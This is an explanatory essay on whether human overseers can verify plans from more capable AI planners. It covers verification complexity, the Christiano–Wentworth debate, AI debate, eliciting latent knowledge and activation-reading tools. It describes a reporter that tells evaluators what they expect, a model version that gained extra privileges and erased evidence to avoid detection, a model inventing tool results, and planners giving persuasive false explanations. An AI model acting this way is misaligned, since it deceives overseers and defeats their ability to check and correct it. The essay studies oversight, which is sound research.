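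Chance makes checking harder in a different way. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) uses the example of building a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat succeeds half the time. Building the castle succeeds half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one. The plan "dig, dig, build" therefore succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.4375. Calculating this probability is easy with two facts to track, but 60 true-or-false facts that affect one another can combine into about 10^18 states.

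Littman and colleagues prove that deciding whether a plan's chance of success exceeds a given threshold is PP-complete. A typical question in the class PP is whether more than half of all possible combinations pass a test, which checking a single combination does not settle. For plans that repeat steps indefinitely, as the gate program does, checking and finding are both PSPACE-complete, so checking is no longer classified as the easier task.

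| Situation | Checking a given plan | Finding a short plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known start, certain effects | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Unknown start, certain effects | coNP-complete | Σ₂P-complete (above NP and coNP) |
| Known start, chance effects | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete (a guess followed by a PP check) |
| Chance effects and repeated steps | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

An estimate is often enough for the engineer. Running the model 10,000 times with random outcomes would usually give the success rate to within one percentage point. That is precise enough if the board requires 80% and 95% of the runs succeed, but not for rare disasters, since a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per run would have only about a 1% chance of appearing even once.

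The model may also have gaps that are marked as such, as in the example of the gate and pump, which has eight possible completions. With forty uncertain conditions, there would be about a trillion. Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models*, prove that calculating a plan's robustness is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions.

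In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and both companies have computer-checked proofs. The hypothesis held that a standard NP-complete logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time. The method in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) takes time that grows more slowly than any exponential. This undermines running-time estimates that assumed the hypothesis, but it does not change any classification in the table or settle whether P equals NP. It would not speed up the engineer's work either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

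### No checker for every agent

Even with unlimited computing time, the board could not build a checker that works for every planner. Jilk proves this for verification against a rule book that forbids some histories and always leaves the agent a permitted action. The proof has six steps:

1. An agent's policy is a program that computes an action from a history.
2. Some policy obeys the rule book, because there is always a permitted action to choose.
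3. Some policy breaks it. Take any forbidden history, go back to the last point at which it was still Good, and write a policy that takes the next action in that history.
4. Obeying the rule book is therefore a property that some programs have and others lack.
5. According to Rice's theorem (1953), no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property of this kind.
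6. So no procedure can decide, for every agent, whether it obeys the rule book.

Step 2 requires an obedient policy that a computer can actually run, and a computable rule book provides one.

The difficulty comes from cases like a gate program that runs one more step of another program every hour and shuts off the river if that other program ever finishes. Until then, the gate program follows the rule about letting two cubic metres a second pass. To know whether it will always follow the rule, the engineer must know whether the other program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide this for all programs.

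The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every agent, but the engineer may still be able to check a particular one. Jilk's example is an agent that never acts, and so breaks no rule against acting badly. A gate program that looks up each combination of readings in a table of 500 rows is not much harder to check, because the engineer can read every row. The problem does not arise for the weir's construction plan, because it is a fixed list of steps. The board can also refuse any program it cannot decide about, although it will then reject some sound ones.

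Proofs about particular agents can still take a lot of work. Jilk points out that developers would have to redo the proof after every change to the code, and that a proof about a system that learns must cover every history it might learn from. Chip makers manage proofs of comparable difficulty, but a chip's specification usually stays the same once design has begun.

Plans that create new agents are even harder to check. Suppose the planner will write a new gate controller every year. The rule book should then permit only controllers that obey the rule book, and Jilk argues that no procedure can decide which controllers do. Making every new controller send its actions through the same filter as the old one might avoid this problem, but it restricts the kinds of controller the planner can build.

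### Yudkowsky's argument against relying on human checks

Jilk's theorem is about obeying rules. Yudkowsky is more concerned with consequences, and with planners that know more than their overseers. He makes the argument in items 28 to 30 of a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, which MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, has published. It depends on the idea of a *pivotal act*, a use of AI powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The argument runs roughly as follows:

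1. The AI is smarter than its overseers in the area where it works. It considers options that they do not, and they cannot foresee everything its outputs will cause.
2. Those outputs take effect through the real world, which is huge and only partly understood. People cannot tell by inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good.
3. If people cannot already carry out a pivotal act, a plan for one will use facts that the AI has worked out and they do not know. At the least, the AI knows that this sequence of actions leads to the desired result.
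4. People therefore cannot use their own knowledge to work out all the results of the plan.
5. If they could fully understand the plan's effects in advance, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that area.
6. So no plan is both powerful enough to be pivotal and simple enough for human checking to make it safe.

Yudkowsky adds that people could not get such a guarantee even about a human as smart as themselves who was trying to fool them. He thinks that the first serious failure could be fatal and that people are not on course to solve the problems on his list in time, though he does not call them unsolvable in principle.

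Step 2 applies to every bridge as well as every AI plan. Authorities still approve bridges because they have seen many and know how bridges fail. The argument therefore depends mostly on step 3, which concerns plans that use unfamiliar facts.

Step 4 does not follow from step 3 without a further assumption. People can often check a fact that they could not have discovered. Nobody can find the two prime factors of a suitably chosen 600-digit number, but a computer can quickly check proposed factors by multiplying them. In the same way, the planner could tell the board that the canals run over limestone caves and suggest pouring dye into a canal to see which springs change colour. This works only if the overseers can understand the fact and test it safely. Steps 4 and 5 also set a very demanding standard by referring to *all* the effects of a plan. To approve a scheme, the board needs only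 good reason to believe that none of its effects will be unacceptable, which takes less knowledge.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, answered the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI systems could well disempower humanity, but he calls the claim that people could not check the systems' proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks the claim conflicts with experience in research and development, where he says checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field.

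He also rejects the idea that safety depends on a single pivotal act. AI systems could reduce the danger gradually, for example by contributing to alignment research or demonstrating the risks convincingly. People would then check many smaller pieces of work instead of one plan to save the world.

Christiano gave several examples of checking being easier than making, in reply to a reader who asked for some. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one. Testing someone else's software is easier than writing it, at least if the programmer explains it and supplies good tests. It is much easier to confirm that general relativity explains what physicists observe than to invent the theory, and much easier to confirm that a computer chip is good than to build one.

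Most of these examples involve something that already exists. Christiano is completely confident that a chip is easier to check than to make if the checker can run experiments on it. He thinks the same is almost certainly true of a chip's design and manufacturing process, but says he has less first-hand experience of judging those. The water board's case is closer to judging a chip's design, because the board has a design but cannot run experiments on the finished scheme.

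Other readers raised further doubts. An expert's main skill may be knowing which questions to ask, and a checker without that skill would not notice what was missing. Subtle mistakes can also survive for a long time, even when nobody is trying to mislead. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

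### Halting programs and piles of sand

Later in 2022, Christiano debated the point with John Wentworth, who also works on AI alignment. Wentworth argued that people misread the lesson of P and NP. Among problems whose answers are easy to check, finding an answer can be harder than checking it, but he argued that this is little evidence about problems in general. Checking is harder in his example of programs that eventually stop. Writing one is trivial, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

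Christiano compared this to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall, which anyone can do by making one twelve inches tall. But if someone else delivers a pile of 6.0000001 inches, the checker needs very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall". In practice the checker would ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if a client asked for a program that stops, and whether the delivered program stopped depended on an unsolved problem in mathematics, the client would send it back.

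The water board can likewise reject a gate program that is too complicated to follow and ask for one that uses a table. Checking only has to work on enough good submissions, not on every possible one. But some excellent schemes may have no version simple enough for the board to approve.

Wentworth replied that sending back unclear work does not help against a planner that is looking for cases the checker will get wrong, because such a planner can produce a flawed program that seems clearly fine. He also thought everyday checking seems easy because people do not expect it to catch everything. Reviewers of scientific papers, for example, are allowed to miss mistakes, and he thought hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers either if including a mistake carried the same penalty.

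They also differed on how reliable checking has to be. Christiano thought a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegating work to AI systems safe. That is plausible when there are many small tasks and the planner loses something each time it is caught. It is much less reassuring for a single irreversible scheme, because catching other frauds may not help if the board misses that one.

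### AI critics

Christiano accepted that proving a large program secure is much harder than writing a secure one, because an attacker can put all their effort into hiding one weakness while a defender has to look everywhere. He proposed using AI systems as critics, since a weakness is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, even when it is very hard to tell whether a program has one.

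The same is true of conformant plans. The engineer cannot simulate a trillion combinations of blocked culverts, but a critic might find one in which the lower fields flood, and the engineer could check it by simulation in minutes.

Christiano asked for an example of software with a weakness that remained hard to confirm after someone had pointed it out. He had looked at winning entries from a contest for programs that look innocent but have hidden harmful behaviour, and found that laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once they were explained. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He also cited jury trials, which he considers very unreliable. He argued that if juries often reach the wrong verdict, there must be many cases where jurors cannot tell which lawyer is right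 even after one has pointed out the other's mistake.

Christiano thought researchers could test this. They could look for flaws that take a person one hour to confirm, then ten, then a hundred, and see how common each kind is. They could also study areas where the truth eventually comes out. An expert can prove that a program has a weakness by breaking into it, even if nobody can follow the expert's explanation. A critic of the irrigation scheme can't do the same, because the only way to fully demonstrate that the wells will run dry is to build it.

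Confirming one flaw is also different from confirming that there are none. If a critic finds no flaws, that is some evidence that a scheme is sound, and a better critic provides stronger evidence. Suppose half of all proposed schemes have a serious flaw, and the critic finds 90% of those flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance of a serious flaw falls from 50% to about 9%. If a second, equally good critic with independent mistakes also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But if both critics learned from the same data, and neither critic's model links the canals to the wells, the second critic adds almost no evidence.

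### AI debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to win debates against each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that the best way to win would be to tell the truth and expose the other side's errors.

A debate can settle questions that are far too large for the judge. Suppose there are 20 uncertain conditions, which gives 1,048,576 combinations, and the planner claims that its scheme works in exactly 900,000 of them. The engineer cannot run them all, but the debate can proceed like this:

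1. The planner divides its total in two: the number of successes if the river gauge works, and the number if it doesn't.
2. The engineer checks that the two numbers add up to 900,000.
3. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two numbers must be wrong, and the critic picks that one.
4. The planner divides that number in the same way, according to the next condition.
5. After 20 rounds only one combination is left, and the engineer simulates it.

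If the original total was false and the critic always picked a false number, the last simulation will contradict the planner. The engineer has done 20 additions and one simulation. Irving and colleagues extended this idea to show that a judge with polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE includes every kind of plan checking in the table. A judge who reads only one side's argument can settle questions in NP.

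"AI safety via debate" describes a small experiment in which the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels of the image. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59% to 89%. The task is much simpler than judging a real plan, and the image already contained the answer.

The critic in the irrigation debate has to know which number is false at every round, and to be sure, it may need to have counted all the successes itself. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which arises when a critic can't identify the false step. A dishonest debater can build a long argument in which one step is wrong but nobody, including that debater, knows which.

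For example, a fast test can show that a 600-digit number is not prime without revealing any of its factors. A dishonest debater could claim that the number is prime and divide this claim into a thousand smaller ones, each saying that a certain range contains no factors. The honest debater would know that at least one of these claims is false but could not tell which without factoring the number. If only one range contains a factor, a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of picking it. The judge cannot simply accept the objection that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could raise it against any long, correct argument.

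In this example the judge could also run the fast test, but there may be no such test for the valley. An AI critic that has studied hundreds of irrigation schemes may correctly predict that this one will lower the water in the wells, yet be unable to identify which of the planner's thousand statements about gravel and seepage is wrong.

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution, *prover-estimator debate*. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true, rather than having to name the false one. The prover then picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, it cannot reliably find a probability to challenge. The paper proves that, under certain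 conditions, an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than its opponent.

The main condition is stability, which means that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. An argument that requires a thousand independent claims to be true can easily fail this condition. If each claim has a 99.9% probability, the argument has a 37% chance of being right, but if each has a 99.99% probability, the chance is 90%, and few judges could tell a 99.9% claim from a 99.99% one. The board could therefore ask for an argument that still holds if a few of its claims are wrong, for example because a reserve supply would protect the villages even if the seepage estimates were wrong. Some good schemes may have no such argument. The result also assumes that the judge can assess the smallest claims correctly, which may not be true if those claims involve concepts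 the judge lacks.

### Testing AI planners against a hidden model

Using AI systems as critics assumes that they can recognise a bad plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) tested planning and self-checking in small artificial worlds. The 50 tasks were described in ordinary language, and one example was moving patients between hospital wards without putting anyone in a dirty bed. Each task had a formal model, hidden from the AI systems, that determined whether each action was possible and whether the plan reached its goal. Ten of the tasks had no solution.

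The researchers tested four language models with six ways of prompting them to write a complete plan in advance. They also tested three designs for agents that acted one step at a time and could check the current state at any time. An impossible action ended the attempt. The best combination of model and prompting method solved 78% of the solvable tasks, but the best agent solved only 40%. The agents could have done as well by collecting the same information, writing a complete plan and then carrying it out. They checked the state before only about 7% of their actions.

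One of the three agent designs included a critic, a second copy of the same model that reviewed each action before the agent took it. The critic barely helped, as impossible actions ended 66% of attempts at solvable tasks with it and 67% without it. It also used up the agent's limited moves, and 15% of attempts ran out, compared with 0.6% without the critic. The researchers point out that the critic saw only what the agent had seen and could not inspect the state directly. They also cite earlier work in which language models made plans worse by criticising them, while reliable external checkers improved them.

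The systems were especially poor at recognizing impossible tasks. They recognized that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, or 9%, and the agents with a critic never did. The systems wrongly declared a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. A planner like this would almost always give the water board a scheme, even if no scheme could meet the board's requirements.

The success rates are a poor guide to current systems. The researchers deliberately chose models without built-in reasoning, versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 that were already old when the study appeared in October 2026, and they ran each combination only once, on 50 tasks. The critic failed for a more general reason, which is that a reviewer with the same information and weaknesses as the planner has little to add.

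### Puzzles and plans

The formal checker in those tests judged every plan correctly because its model was the entire world of the tests. A hospital bed was dirty if the model listed it as dirty, and nothing outside the model could affect it. Similarly, the timetable puzzle's list of farms and ditches contains everything needed to judge a solution, so two people who check one carefully will agree, even if finding a solution is hard.

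The outcome of a plan for the valley depends on the valley itself. A checker that used the planner's model could simulate the plan without error and approve it, and the wells could still run dry. The complexity results measure how much work it takes to get from a model to a conclusion, so they don't measure how far the model differs from the valley.

Wentworth returned to this point in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), arguing that most real problems are not in NP. Someone who wants the best fridge for their long-term needs cannot write down a test that identifies it. Even a formal proof that one model is best would not help, because the buyer could not tell whether its assumptions about those needs were right. In another of his examples, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once. If the launch fails, a worker may never learn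 whether their part was to blame. In a scheme like the valley's, planners may likewise be unable to tell, even from the result, which prediction was wrong.

A commenter replied that buyers do not need the best fridge, only one that improves their lives for reasonable effort, and that modern life depends on people successfully relying on work they could not do themselves. This is a fair answer for fridges, which millions of people have already used and reviewed, but a weaker one for a scheme nobody has built before.

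Most real plans contain some puzzles, which can be checked from the documents alone. The board's engineer can check the budget, the watering timetable and the logic of the gate program this way, and AI critics can make that work much faster. Other parts of the plan need evidence from the valley. If two AI systems disagree about whether canal water reaches the wells, they may be unable to settle the question by argument, but they can tell the board where to drill to find out.

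## When the planner knows more than the overseer

The board has to know what to look for before it can decide where to drill, and the planner may base its forecasts on something the board has never heard of. Suppose the planner's network, trained on records from thousands of farms, has learned to track a measure that combines clay type, dissolved salts and time since the ground last dried out. When this measure gets high enough, the soil seals about 20 centimetres down and water stops draining through it. (The process is invented, as are all the valley's numbers in this section.) The soil has never sealed in the valley, where the fields dry out every summer. Under the new scheme the fields would stay damp, and after eight years the soil would seal. The moisture sensors are above the level of the seal, so they would show wet soil while the roots below dried out.

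The engineer has no word for this process and would not discover it by rereading the plan. But she may know things the planner's model leaves out, such as that the water in the village wells drops whenever the canals close for repairs. The board therefore can't simply replace its own model with the planner's.

### Predicting the result without the moves

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write about an intelligence greater than a human's, and his editor, John Campbell, told him that nobody could write that story. *Vingean uncertainty*, an essay on the problem, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play equally well by making that move. Its programmers could not do this, but they could still expect it to win. As a planner gets better, people become less sure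 what it will do but more sure how things will turn out. The exception is a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves.

An observer can forecast the result of a game without building that forecast up from forecasts of the moves. The essay illustrates this with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks each move at random, using the probabilities that the observer gives to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both players. But suppose that on ten turns the observer gives a probability of one half to each of two moves, one of which loses the game. RandomBlue has about one chance in a thousand of avoiding all ten losing moves, while Deep Blue can probably tell which ones they are. A surprising move by RandomBlue is therefore probably a mistake, whereas one by Deep Blue suggests that it has found something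 the observer missed.

Deep Blue's programmers had good grounds for their forecast. They knew the program's goal, and its past games showed its strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%, however unpredictable the moves are. The rules of chess cover everything that can happen in a game, so Deep Blue's model had no missing variables. The forecast was also about winning, the one result the program was built to bring about. Nobody could have predicted how many pawns it would have left, because it would give up pawns whenever that helped it win.

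The valley meets few of these conditions. If the planner searches for schemes with good moisture readings, and its earlier schemes achieved them, the board can be fairly confident that the readings will be good. But the roots and the wells are like the pawns, since the planner will protect them only where this helps the readings. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies the same reasoning to an agent that builds its own successor and must approve the design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe or do. The board is in a similar position with the gate program, and needs another way to check the results it cares about.

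### The guarded vault

The planner may already have the information. A network that correctly predicts the sensor readings after the soil seals probably represents the sealing somewhere in its calculations. The problem of extracting such information is called *eliciting latent knowledge*. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains the problem using the example of a vault that holds a diamond.

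An AI system controls the machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions that lead to footage they would like. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake. Both would look equally good on camera, but the predictor would have to take the swap into account to predict the footage correctly in the second case.

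Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are sensible but not enough, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools them all. In the board's case, moisture sensors buried a metre down would reveal the sealed soil, but the board has no reason to bury any there. Christiano and colleagues propose asking the system whether the diamond is still in the room, which is a simple question even when the events behind it are complicated. The board can likewise ask whether the roots will have water in ten years, even if it has no concept of sealing soil.

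### Two reporters with the same answers

To get answers, developers could add a *reporter*, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. They could train it on cases where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases. Two very different reporters would do well in this training. A *direct translator* answers according to what the predictor's model contains. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the plan and the predicted readings. For the question "Are the roots wet or dry?", they would answer as follows:

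| Case | Predicted sensor reading | Roots | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal watering | wet | wet | wet | wet |
| Gate stuck shut | dry | dry | dry | dry |
| Worker empties a bucket over the sensor | wet | dry | dry | dry |
| Soil seals | wet | dry | dry | wet |

The first three cases can be used for training because the board can tell what happened in each (the plan lists the bucket). Both reporters answer these correctly and differ only in the fourth, where the board itself would give the wrong answer. Predictable mistakes in the training data make matters worse, because training then favours the human simulator. If people predictably mislabel 10 of 1,000 cases, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

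Christiano and colleagues looked for a conceivable case in which each possible remedy would fail. In one remedy, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then labels what really happened. This would catch a reporter that copies the observer. But a reporter that reasoned as well as possible within human knowledge would pass, and it would still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody knows.

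AI assistants, including the critics and debaters described earlier, could teach people the missing physics. However, training a network to predict may take far fewer resources than training one to explain. For example, a future system that predicts how proteins fold might need only a fraction of the resources required for one that could explain why each protein folds as it does. People could also try to adopt the predictor's model, but its categories may be so different from theirs that none corresponds to "diamond" or "root". This problem is called *ontology mismatch*.

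Other remedies compare answers across cases. Suppose two fields have nearly identical plans and readings, but only one has a deep sensor that would reveal the sealing. A reporter that mentions dry roots only in the field with the sensor is probably telling people what they would believe anyway. But a reporter could pass this test by learning to keep its false answers consistent.

This standard is deliberately strict, since one conceivable failure is enough to reject a method. The arguments therefore show that a reporter's good score on questions people can answer is weak evidence about its answers to questions they can't, but not that reporters trained in these ways would usually be dishonest.

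### A proof about training on answers

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned part of this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an answer as *truthful* if it is correct, and as *honest* if it is the most probable answer under the agent's own model. A planner whose model has no link between canals and wells could honestly tell the board that the wells will stay full. Honesty gives the board access to the planner's model but does not correct the model's mistakes.

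One theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Every agent that is fully capable at the training objective will then say what the evaluator believes instead of what its own model implies. Another theorem covers an evaluator who would make mistakes only outside training. In training, honest answers and answers that the evaluator would accept then earn the same reward. If nothing else in the training method favors one capable agent over another, it may produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

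The second theorem gives no probability for this, so honest agents might still be the usual result. It also doesn't rule out methods that use more than the agent's answers, such as inspecting its internal state. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables. The sealing soil violates this assumption, and they point out that even defining an honest answer may be difficult when it fails.

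*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes telling a model during training how good the oversight is, then asking it in deployment for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The model would have to extrapolate from the evaluators it was trained with to one that never existed, so it could still generalise wrongly.

### Reading the planner's internal state

Much recent work tries to translate a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input, into ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model that receives another model's activations and a question about them. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), developers train such oracles on questions with known answers, such as questions about a hidden instruction. This resembles the vault's original training method and leaves the same doubt about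 questions whose answers nobody knows.

A *natural language autoencoder* can be trained without known answers. One network describes an activation in English, a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a small language model. They gave the model pieces of writing and asked for the writer's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written. They worded each question in 32 ways, and for almost every wording the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the writing itself. Its activations therefore held information that it did not report when asked directly.

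Anthropic has used the method to audit much larger models. Bazzani and Mossing describe how an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. According to the descriptions of its activations, it did so to avoid detection.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by having an AI judge reward claims it could verify and penalise those it could refute. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they used it only briefly at the end. Such a judge could not check a claim about sealing soil if it, too, had no concept of the process. Longer training also made some descriptions less useful to auditors even as the reconstructions improved, perhaps because details that matter to an auditor add little to the reconstruction.

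*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also objects that an activation can fit its description in experiments and still represent something else. For example, an activation described as a model's belief that it is being tested might differ between tests and real use because it represents how artificial the prompt looks. Similarly, a description that mentions "sealing soil" might come from an activation that only tracks long wet spells.

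*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is more optimistic. It relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that different learners tend to learn the same concepts because the structure of the world favours them. If the hypothesis holds, a soil scientist could probably learn to recognise the planner's concept even though it is new. However, the essay describes the evidence from current models as mixed. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there but did not mention it when asked about Rome.

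The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on the more basic problem of explaining mathematically why a network behaves as it does. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) aims to understand a network's outputs better than random sampling allows. ARC had also hoped to detect when a prediction looks good for an abnormal reason, such as a hacked camera. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, describes that work as mostly on hold because nobody has stated the idea precisely. In *returning to arc*, Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Anthropic still lists eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

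### When people misjudge what the system will do

The gap between the two models also affects what the board asks for. People choose a goal by imagining how the system will pursue it, and they may be wrong. Mechergui and Sreedharan study this problem in *Goal Alignment* (2024) using methods from *human-aware planning*, in which a system keeps a model of what its user believes about it.

In one example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The quickest plan uses some poor tea leaves at the bottom of the cupboard, but the user wants the good ones and hasn't said so. The user suggests that the robot fetch a ladder, climb it, take down the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can still simulate the suggested plan in the user's model to find the result the user expects, in which the tea is made from good leaves and the ladder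 has been used. The real goal must be some part of that result. The robot asks which parts matter, learns that the ladder doesn't, and looks for another way to reach the good leaves.

A robot would not learn everything people want by asking "Is that all you want?", because people leave out things they cannot imagine being any other way. Someone asking for tea would not think to specify that it should be made with water, but could easily answer if the robot asked whether they would mind tea without it.

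The water board's engineer could likewise sketch her own scheme, such as patching the worst leaks by hand. In her model, this brings more water to the fields and leaves the wells full. A planner that expected its own scheme to lower the water in the wells could then ask whether full wells matter, but a planner that had missed the link between canals and wells still would not ask.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested their method on 25 standard planning problems, using simulated users whose models lacked some of the preconditions and effects of actions. In 13 of the problems, the planner didn't need to ask any questions because it found a plan that achieved everything the user expected. In one of these, the simpler method of asking about every expected fact would have taken 69 questions. The method saved few questions in block-stacking problems, for example asking 6.4 on average instead of 7.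 It assumes that the planner knows what the user believes and that both describe the world in the same terms. No real people took part, so the results do not show how well the method works with a board whose beliefs the planner has to guess.

### Model reconciliation

A planner can try to correct the overseer's expectations instead of adapting to them. In *model reconciliation*, the planner compares its own model with the overseer's and looks for the smallest set of corrections that would make its plan the best one in the overseer's model too.

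Suppose the board expects the planner to repair the canal that serves the eastern farms, but it proposes a pipe instead. The board thinks that the repair would cost 3 million and the pipe 5 million. The planner's model differs from the board's in four ways:

| Correction | Effect on cost (millions) |
|---|---|
| A. The canal needs a retaining wall | repair +1.5 |
| B. The canal needs new gates | repair +1.0 |
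| C. The pipe can follow an old road cutting | pipe −0.4 |
| D. The pipe has to cross a marsh | pipe +0.7 |

With all four corrections, the repair costs 5.5 million and the pipe 5.3 million, so the planner prefers the pipe. No single correction would change the board's mind. The only pair that would is A and B, which together raise the cost of the repair to 5.5 million and leave the pipe at 5 million. The smallest explanation is therefore that the canal needs a wall and new gates.

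Both facts are true, but the board now thinks the pipe saves 0.5 million when it saves only 0.2 million. If somebody later mentions the marsh, the pipe will appear to cost 5.7 million and the board will favour the repair again, until it also hears about the road cutting. The board could avoid this by asking for every difference that affects the comparison, including those that count against the plan, but this would be hard if there were thousands of differences instead of four.

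Reconciliation also treats the planner's model as correct. If the planner is wrong about the wells, its "correction" could lead the engineer to abandon a correct belief. Mechergui and Sreedharan list three kinds of mismatch between people and planners, in knowledge, reasoning ability and vocabulary. The pipe example involves only knowledge. For the sealing soil, the planner would first have to explain the concept in terms the board understands, perhaps by comparing the soil to the clay lining of a pond.

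### Explanations that correct and explanations that persuade

An explanation corrects the board's model if it helps the board predict what will happen. It merely persuades if it makes approval more likely whether or not the scheme is good. The two can look the same to the person who hears them, but a comparison of approval rates can separate them. Suppose an equal number of good and bad schemes come before a board:

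| | Good schemes approved | Bad schemes approved | Share of approved schemes that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Persuasive explanations | 90% | 70% | 44% |
| Corrective explanations | 90% | 10% | 10% |

Both kinds of explanation raise approval of good plans by the same amount, so only a test that includes bad plans can show the difference between them. The comparison requires plans whose results are already known, so it is less informative about a plan unlike any before it.

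A planner trained to win approval would learn to give whatever explanations increase approval, including false ones. The ARC researcher treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem, and calls it the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. The board also cannot assume that an explanation includes everything relevant in the planner's internal state. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B office tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and studied the cases where it invented a result without saying so. Descriptions of its activations sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that its internal state represented the result as invented.

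The board can rely less on explanations if it asks for predictions it can check. Suppose the planner warns that the soil will seal, and the engineer doubts it. She could choose 20 farms in other districts where the fields have stayed wet for a decade, ask the planner to predict where the ground will be dry beneath a wet surface, and dig to check. If the predictions were right and her own model could not have made them, she would have good reason to take the warning seriously, even if she did not understand the process. She should choose the farms herself, because a planner seeking approval could pick only those where it was sure to be right.

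## How well people and AI systems foresee the results of plans

If the engineer digs at her 20 farms, she will have a small record of how often the planner's predictions come true. Researchers have collected larger records for people, language models and learned simulators, but few of these records measure exactly what the water board needs to know. A forecaster who can predict next year's rainfall may not know how lining the canals will affect the wells. If one plan in ten is bad, a checker can be right about 90% of plans and still approve every bad one.

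### Which programmes will change behaviour

*A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a *megastudy* as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at once, on one sample and with the same objectively measured outcome. A megastudy is a good test of foresight because outsiders can forecast how well each treatment will do before they see the results.

In the best-known example, published in 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tried to get a gym chain's members to exercise more. According to *Megastudies*, a review of the method, 30 scientists from 15 US universities worked in small teams to design 54 programmes and tested them on 61,293 people. The most successful programme offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout. It raised weekly visits by up to 27%, according to *A Crowdsourced Megastudy of 12 Digital Single-Session Interventions for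 Depression*. About 45% of the programmes had a measurable effect during the four weeks they ran, but only 8% did afterwards.

Milkman and colleagues asked public health professors, practitioners of applied behavioural science and members of the public to forecast the results of a set of programmes. The forecasters failed to identify the most effective programmes and greatly overestimated the benefits.

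Experts may still be able to tell a sensible programme from an absurd one. Scientists designed all 54 programmes, so each had a plausible idea behind it, and the differences between them were fairly small. But a board choosing among several schemes from a competent planner is in much the same position. Its members' hunches about which scheme farmers will respond to best are weak evidence, and the board would learn more by trying two or three versions on a few farms each.

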